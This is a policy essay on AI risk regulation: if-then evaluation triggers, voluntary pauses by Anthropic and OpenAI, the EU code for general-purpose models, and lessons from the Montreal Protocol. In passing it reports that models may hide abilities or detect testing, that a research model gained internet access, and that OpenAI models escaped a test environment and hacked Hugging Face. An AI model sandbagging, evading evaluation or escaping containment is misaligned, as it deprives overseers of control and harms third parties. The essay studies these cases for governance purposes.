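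Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met, which counts in its favour. But the declaration didn't automatically stop anything, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical development work, security research and more systematic checks of whether models behave as intended. Admitting that a threshold has been met is much easier when the consequence is more monitoring rather than a halt to training, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would apply a trigger that cost it billions.

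Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the decision from a filing required by securities law, which protects investors.

The usual remedy is an outside evaluator, and METR's work shows the value and limits of using one. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or training. That reason stops applying as models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

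For that review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers studied internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check a decision based on those forecasts.

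Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority. In 1972, the EPA could subpoena carmakers, whereas METR depends on companies inviting it. But METR's work had some value, because it published a conclusion that was awkward for the company that had invited it, shortly before that company sold shares to the public.

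In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for a law, one of which is to require evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A public authority would at least make those judgments without a commercial interest in the outcome.

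### When tests miss the ability

Laboratory experiments with volunteers and harmless substitutes are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most developers relied on tests that were deliberately easier than the real task. If a model can't answer textbook questions about biology, it almost certainly can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

A model that fails the easy test is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. As models improve and pass the easy tests, those tests no longer provide evidence of safety. The developer then has to run the slow experiment or treat the threshold as met.

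A test result is only a minimum estimate of a model's ability, so Karnofsky recommends giving skilled researchers time and money to draw out its best performance. In practice, researchers may get little of either. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for its own tests of Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

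The best available reply is to add a safety margin, so that the obligation starts when tests suggest a model is getting close to the dangerous ability, before there is proof that the model has it. A margin can compensate for tests that understate ability somewhat, but not for a model that deliberately hides most of what it can do. Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous ability.

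### When the safeguards aren't ready

A margin also buys time to build the safeguards. If an ability grows at a steady rate, the time it buys is:

notice = doubling time × log2(dangerous level / trigger level)

METR's time horizons can illustrate the size of margin needed, although no dangerous ability will follow them exactly. The table shows how early the trigger has to be, as a share of the dangerous level:

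| Time needed to build safeguards | Trigger at a 7-month doubling | Trigger at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1% |

Suppose models become dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours, and the safeguards take a year to build. At the faster rate, the trigger has to be set at 10 hours to leave a full year. Drafters who assumed the slower rate would set it at 30 hours, and would get only about six months' notice if progress followed the faster rate. An if-then rule takes effect sooner when AI advances faster, but whether it leaves enough time to build the safeguards still depends on how well its drafters forecast that pace.

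Large margins also make the trigger less selective. If safeguards take two years, the trigger is at 1% of the dangerous level, and many harmless models will exceed it. The condition would then exclude so few large models that legislators might as well apply the safeguards to all of them from a fixed date.

Triggers based on forecasts, like Anthropic's, can give notice without setting the threshold so low. They also avoid waiting for test results to show acceleration, which happens only after the faster research has taken place. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result. A company can move its forecast for reaching a threshold from next spring to next autumn, and nobody can prove it wrong until the model exists.

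More notice doesn't help if nobody knows how to build the safeguard. In 2024, users could still bypass models' restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this by any particular time. Under a strict if-then rule, the developer would have to hold the model back indefinitely. California's regulator faced a similar choice when batteries weren't ready, and it gave way. A government would come under at least as much pressure over a model that customers wanted and foreign rivals were about to match.

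### Rivals and planning

A company that stops alone may just give its lead to a competitor that continues. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary policies include an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's policy has had an appendix on competitors since version 3.0.

Escape clauses make a commitment easier to sign, but they can release everyone at once. If two companies each suspect the other of cutting corners, both can invoke the clause, even if both are wrong. Karnofsky expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need regulation behind them, because laws can bind all the developers in a country. Those laws would still leave out developers abroad. Amodei estimates that American companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a long stop in one country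 would probably need an agreement with the other.

A more ordinary problem is that the event's timing is uncertain. Car suppliers could plan factories around 2035, but nobody can hire staff for "when a model reaches threshold X". Karnofsky answers that developers forecast their own progress and can work back from those forecasts to schedule safeguards. Anthropic has said that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for the next level of its policy.

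That is a fair answer for developers, but a new testing laboratory can't see their confidential forecasts, and it needs customers, premises and accreditation before the first dangerous model arrives. The EU's experience with testing bodies suggests that laboratories, and the authorities that approve them, need a date more than developers do.

### Companies that stopped without a law

In autumn 2026, two leading developers held back some of their work without being legally ordered to. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

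On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It had also paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

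These decisions refute the most cynical view, that no company will slow down unless the law forces it. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had read Anthropic's share filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

But only OpenAI's pause clearly followed an event. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused Anthropic's delay. The company had recently set a higher standard for the next generation of models and didn't yet meet it. This resembles an if-then rule, except that Anthropic wrote the condition shortly before applying it. OpenAI's event was also unusually easy to recognise, because a model had gone somewhere it wasn't supposed to go. But a rule triggered by an incident like this takes effect only after a safeguard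 has failed.

The pauses were also small compared with what a serious trigger might require. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The group expects a longer delay from another Anthropic measure, an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Keeping this up throughout the period of rapid automation would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would produce a delay of about two months in the model.

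A waiting period usefully combines an event with a date. It starts when a developer finishes training a model, and everyone then knows when the restriction ends. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so someone still has to decide which models qualify. That is simpler than deciding whether a model could help build a weapon, though companies could still dispute the decision.

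Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic's delay changed its plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious breach of trust and that an insider would probably expose it. The second commenter may well be right, but a regulator would want records of computer use.

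Both companies acted while their industry was under intense public scrutiny, and Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks before its announcement. They might behave differently under less scrutiny, or if a stop had to last eighteen months. Other developers may not stop at all. The biggest gap in the evidence is how often a warning sign appeared and training continued. Judging how reliable voluntary triggers are would require that count, and companies have little reason to announce such cases.

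## How can dates for AI evaluations be written so that they survive change?

A company that writes its own trigger can also rewrite it. A law is harder to change, so its drafters have to be careful about what they fix in advance. They can set a date for the duty to evaluate models and leave the tests open. They can also make the start depend on an event, allow extensions, order reviews or let the law expire. Governments have tried or proposed all of these, mostly outside AI:

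| Design | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date for the duty, method left open | EU rules for general-purpose AI models, 2025 | People disagree about what the method requires |
| Conditional start with a long-stop date | The Commission's 2025 proposal for high-risk AI | The long-stop date arrives and the event hasn't happened |
| Extension only on evidence | Exemptions for asthma inhalers under the Montreal Protocol | Applicants hold most of the evidence |
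| Review that can tighten the rule | CFC dates under the Montreal Protocol | The majority may want to loosen it |
| Expiry unless renewed | US ban on assault weapons, 1994 to 2004 | Protection ends if legislators do nothing |

Without a long-stop date, a rule that depends on an event can be delayed for years. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices requires manufacturers to use a shared database called Eudamed, but only from six months after the Commission announces that the database works. The Commission had planned to finish it by 2020 but announced the first working parts in November 2025. The law contained no latest date that would have put pressure on the Commission to finish sooner.

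Expiry clauses have a mixed record too. Congress let the assault weapons ban lapse after ten years. It also put an expiry date on sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that temporary laws can suit fields where legislators are uncertain and expect to learn. This approach only works if someone evaluates the law before it expires and legislators read the evaluation.

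For AI, it would probably be better to let the tests expire than the duty to evaluate. A law could approve each test for, say, 18 months, after which developers could no longer rely on it unless the regulator renewed it. A saturated benchmark would lapse without anyone having to prove it useless, and developers would still have to evaluate their models. The AI Act contains a weaker expiry clause, under which the Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

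### The EU's code for general-purpose models

From 2 August 2025, the AI Act required developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the dangers. The Act contains little about how to do this and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

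Outside experts led the drafting of the safety chapter. Three groups wrote it, covering risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Their chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, safety chapter). Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the whole process (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

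The code, like the standards for high-risk AI, was late. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Technology companies had pressed for a delay, but the Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The date could stay in place partly because the duty didn't depend on the code. Companies could comply by other means and had a year before the Commission could fine them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, would treat signatories that needed more time as acting in good faith. If the code had failed, the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. It also helped that the delay was only ten weeks and affected a small number of large companies.

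Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. High-risk systems sold to private customers have no such deadline.

### What signatories have to test

The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for dangers not on the list.

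For each of the four, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above anything the model has reached. The developer then evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests are weak or the safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer therefore writes its own if-then rule, which a regulator can ask to see.

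The code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" instead of naming a particular test. Its glossary defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that developers accept. An appendix, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires testers to draw out as much of a model's ability as a likely misuser could, which may mean giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. Testers must also minimise deception by the model during the test.

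A developer that relied on a benchmark every model passes would therefore probably be in breach, even though nobody had amended the code. The breach would be harder to prove, because the AI Office would have to show what the forefront was on the day of the test, against a company that may employ many of the people who define it. An earlier draft contained performance indicators, which might have given officials something more definite to check. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and told readers not to expect them back.

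The code combines regular dates with events:

| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again after important changes |
| Lighter tests | At points the developer chooses, such as an amount of training compute |
| Check of the company's safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines it |
| Updated report on the most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
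| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days of learning that the model was involved |

A material improvement in evaluation methods is one of the events that require a new report. If researchers find a better way to detect hidden abilities, a developer may have to update its report on a model it released months earlier. This helps address outdated tests without a vote in Parliament. But the developer initially decides whether the improvement is material.

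Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. There is an exception for models that are similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, but the developer must run lightweight benchmarks and show that the new model scores no higher. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, though it relies on the kind of test that saturates fastest.

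### How the code changes

The Commission reviews the code at least every two years, so the first review should happen by summer 2027. It can propose an update sooner if the technology or the risks change. Signatories then receive the new text and an invitation to sign it, which they can decline. They can also withdraw from the code at any time.

A developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing them with the code, and warns that they may face more requests for information and access. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the code does not.

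The incentives to sign have worked fairly well so far. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A stricter edition would test those incentives more, because companies would know exactly what the extra requirements cost and could remain signatories to the old edition instead.

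Between revisions, officials can explain the text without changing it. The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and their fourth meeting, in July 2026, dealt partly with safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret a single commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for risk. The report includes a detailed checklist, but it appeared 15 months after the code, and responsibility within companies must be one of the slower-moving topics in the field.

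### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict a model's sale or recall the model, and it can commission evaluations with access to source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

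The AI Office began cautiously. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says informal talks with companies remain the "first tool of choice", and formal powers are for cases where talks aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

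*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In an open letter, civil-society groups and researchers urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

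In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The code goes further than the Act here by asking companies to assess risk during development too, but it applies only to those that signed it. If a rule ties evaluations to the release date, they will miss anything a model does before then.

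The office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026, 36 people worked in the safety unit, which evaluates models. A few days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. But in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, so most of the new staff had probably gone to other units or hadn't started yet.

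### The treaty that brought its dates forward

In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but were still arguing about its cause. Governments therefore agreed on a moderate cut and a way to revise it. Rich countries' limits on CFC consumption, measured against 1986, changed like this:

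| Meeting | Schedule for rich countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% cut in 1993, 50% cut in 1998, no end date |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut in 1995, 85% in 1997, complete end in 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut in 1994, complete end in 1996 |

In five years, a 50% cut due in 1998 became a complete end in 1996.

The treaty requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments can then "adjust" the schedule for any chemical already on the treaty's list. They try to reach consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. That majority originally had to account for at least half of total consumption, but since a later amendment it must instead include a majority of the rich countries and a majority of the developing ones. An adjustment normally binds every member six months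 after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The same procedure could in principle have made the dates later. They became earlier because the scientific findings grew more alarming and the substitutes improved. By the London meeting, researchers had strong evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The technology panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which replacements worked in factories. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes, so they had less reason to fight earlier dates. Puller's account of firms that profit from strict standards fits this case well.

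The treaty also handled extensions sensibly, by limiting them to particular uses. After 1996, a government could get an exemption only for a use that was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and only if no acceptable substitute existed. Asthma inhalers qualified for years, but hairspray didn't. By contrast, the EPA's evidence-based extension in 1973 covered the whole car industry. An equivalent AI rule would allow extra time only for a kind of evaluation that nobody can yet perform, while the others started as planned.

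But evidence-based exemptions can become routine. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, by 2005. American growers argued that they had no good alternative for crops such as strawberries, and got exemptions for about another decade. The growers knew far more than the panel did about whether the alternatives worked on their fields. An AI developer applying for more time would have the same advantage.

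CFCs also had a stable unit of measurement, which AI evaluations lack. AI rules can still use the same division of labour, in which legislators decide which dangers to control and a quicker procedure changes the timing. The EU could, for example, let a qualified majority of member states bring an evaluation date forward by up to a year, on the advice of the AI Act's scientific panel.

### Does the AI Act's review timetable keep up?

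*Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found few American programmes that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge. Limits on air pollution came closest. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review them every five years with an independent scientific committee. After the agency set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for research into their effects, and the EPA tightened the limits in 2006 and 2012. But the EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and campaigners have had to sue it to get a review finished.

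The AI Act contains a good many reviews. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, has roughly this timetable:

| Subject | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | 2025 | Every year |
| Transparency duties, supervision and new high-risk areas | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office | August 2028 | No fixed interval |
| The whole Act | August 2029 | Every four years |

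The yearly review doesn't cover evaluations of general-purpose models. These are reviewed only with the whole Act, unless the Commission revises the code or acts on the compute threshold first. In four years, the time horizons METR measures would grow about a hundredfold at the older rate of doubling and ten thousandfold at the recent one. The second figure is not a sound basis for planning, but even a hundredfold increase is too much change to leave to one review.

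Article 112 does allow tightening. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology, but Parliament and the Council would then have to pass them. California's legislature would likewise have to pass any changes recommended in the yearly advice on the state's definitions.

A faster cycle for evaluations would need more people, and a rough estimate shows how many. Suppose ten developers submit reports and four officials need six weeks to check each one properly. The office also tests 15 new models a year, about as many as Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier, with four people working on each for eight weeks. Finally, each revision of the tests takes a year's work from two specialists for each of the code's four dangers. With 44 working weeks in a year, that gives:

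| Work | Full-time staff, yearly cycle | Full-time staff, half-yearly cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Checking developers' reports | 5 | 11 |
| Testing new models | 11 | 11 |
| Revising the tests | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 38 |

These inputs are guesses, and doubling the time per report or model would change the totals a lot. On these guesses, a half-yearly cycle would occupy nearly all of the safety unit's staff of about 40, leaving almost nobody to investigate incidents, handle complaints or prepare a case against a company that disputes a fine. A yearly cycle looks feasible with the present staff.

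Expertise is probably the tighter limit. On these figures, up to 16 people would have to write new tests, including biologists who can judge whether advice on growing a virus is correct and security researchers who can tell whether an attack works reliably or succeeded by luck. The EU could buy some of this expertise from outside evaluators, but it would still need enough specialists of its own to recognise a bad test.

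The part of planned adaptation that produces knowledge is further along than the staffing. Signatories must run open-ended tests on models, give the office random samples of their results and admit outside evaluators. The office could learn a lot from this material if it had enough staff to read it.

### One law in three versions

Suppose a parliament passes a law in January 2027 requiring developers to evaluate advanced models from January 2029. It could write the law in three ways:

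- **Named tests:** The law lists six existing tests and a pass mark for each. They apply from 1 January 2029.
- **Updated code:** From 1 January 2029, developers must run state-of-the-art evaluations for four listed dangers. A regulator publishes a code by January 2028 and revises it every six months.
- **Conditional start:** The duty begins six months after the regulator finds that adequate tests and accredited evaluators exist, and on 1 January 2029 at the latest.

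In one possible future, researchers take until April 2030 to find a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The law with named tests starts on time and looks like a success, because the six tests existed before the vote and every developer can run them. By 2029 most new models pass the tests or detect that they are being tested, so the certificates mean little. When the better method arrives, the law still requires the old tests. An amendment as fast as the EU's in 2026 would take until about the end of 2030. If it took as long as the AI Act itself, it would not be finished until mid-2033.

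Under the updated code, the duty also starts on time, but the January 2029 edition has to state that no test can rule out hidden abilities. It can require the best partial methods, a wider safety margin and more access for outsiders. The July 2030 edition can then include the new method. Developers would surely ask for a postponement in 2028, as companies did before the EU's code came out. They would have a weaker case than the makers of high-risk systems had in 2026, because a company can always use the best methods that exist.

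Under the conditional start, the regulator can't honestly find that the tests are adequate, so the long-stop date applies. Developers have spent 2028 waiting for a notice that never came, and some have prepared very little. If the law doesn't specify what to do without approved tests, developers now have a duty but no defined way to meet it, and parliament will probably postpone it.

In the other scenario, the danger comes early, when a developer discovers in July 2027 that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

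The named tests don't apply for another 18 months. Over that period, time horizons would grow 32-fold at the recent pace, and other developers would probably reach the same ability. The updated code has the same 18-month gap, though its first edition would at least give careful companies something to follow from January 2028. Under the conditional start, the duty would begin in April 2028, nine months before the long-stop date, if the biological tests are ready and the regulator makes its finding in October 2027. But this works only if the regulator can decide one danger at a time, because otherwise the biological tests would go unused while it waits for adequate tests for deception.

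| Version | Test methods come late | Danger comes in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Named tests | Starts on time with outdated tests, which stay until parliament amends the law | No duty until January 2029 |
| Updated code | Starts on time with partial tests; new method from July 2030 | No duty until January 2029, but a code to follow from January 2028 |
| Conditional start | Starts on the long-stop date, perhaps with no approved tests | Duty from April 2028 if the regulator can act on one danger alone |

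The updated code works best if tests arrive late, while the conditional start is the best option if danger comes early. A drafter could combine them by keeping the code and the January 2029 date but letting the regulator bring the date forward for a single danger with six months' notice. The duty would still begin too late for the July 2027 model, so the regulator would also need an emergency power to hold back a release.

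The law should also include a default for missing tests. It could require a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability to apply the safeguards as if the model had it. Late tests would then cost developers money, so they would have a reason to help build them. By contrast, makers of high-risk systems got another 16 months when standards were late. The drawback is that some harmless models would carry expensive safeguards. As with any strict if-then rule, parliament would also come under pressure to give way if nobody knew how to build the safeguards.

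### Who gets to change the rules?

An updated code gives a lot of power to unelected people. Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the EU's code, and it isn't entirely voluntary, because companies that refuse to sign it can expect more scrutiny. But legislators had already decided that developers must evaluate their most advanced models and reduce the risks. They left out the methods, which most of them couldn't have chosen well. Legislators can also keep more control if they want it. For example, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, and under the Montreal Protocol, panels only advise while governments vote. A law could let the regulator revise tests alone but require a political vote to add a danger or move a date.

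Companies object that they can't plan for rules that change every six months. AI developers have short release cycles, so they can adapt to a new test more easily than carmakers can adapt to a new emissions limit, but they still need notice. A regulator could publish each edition on a fixed day and apply it only to models released at least three months later. In *Sunset Clauses and Experimental Regulations* (2015), Ranchordás argues that temporary laws needn't undermine legal certainty. Firms can plan more easily for a change they expect than for a permanent rule that legislators suddenly postpone, as the makers of high-risk systems found out in 2026. Small developers have a stronger objection, because reading a new code twice a year is nearly as much work for them as it is for OpenAI. The EU's code lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports.

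Industry influence is the hardest objection to answer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because developers still partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The wording of the code partly supports this, since developers define their own risk tiers and "best practice" means whatever they accept among themselves. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, so that outsiders can compare them without the regulator dictating the answers.

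Regulators can't realistically exclude companies, which know the most about their own models. The ozone panels relied on industry engineers and still supported faster cuts. But those engineers came from many companies with different interests, including some that wanted to sell substitutes. The leading AI developers all share an interest in cheap evaluations, and independent test makers are still small. A regulator could offset this by paying outside evaluators from a levy on developers, so that no company chooses its own evaluator, and by publishing its reasons whenever it rejects a stricter test.

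The EU's code also lets companies choose whether to sign each new edition, so the Commission has to consider which signatures it might lose before making the code stricter. In the 2027 law, parliament could remove this weakness by making every edition binding on all developers of advanced models, while still allowing a company to use a different method if it proves that the method is at least as good.
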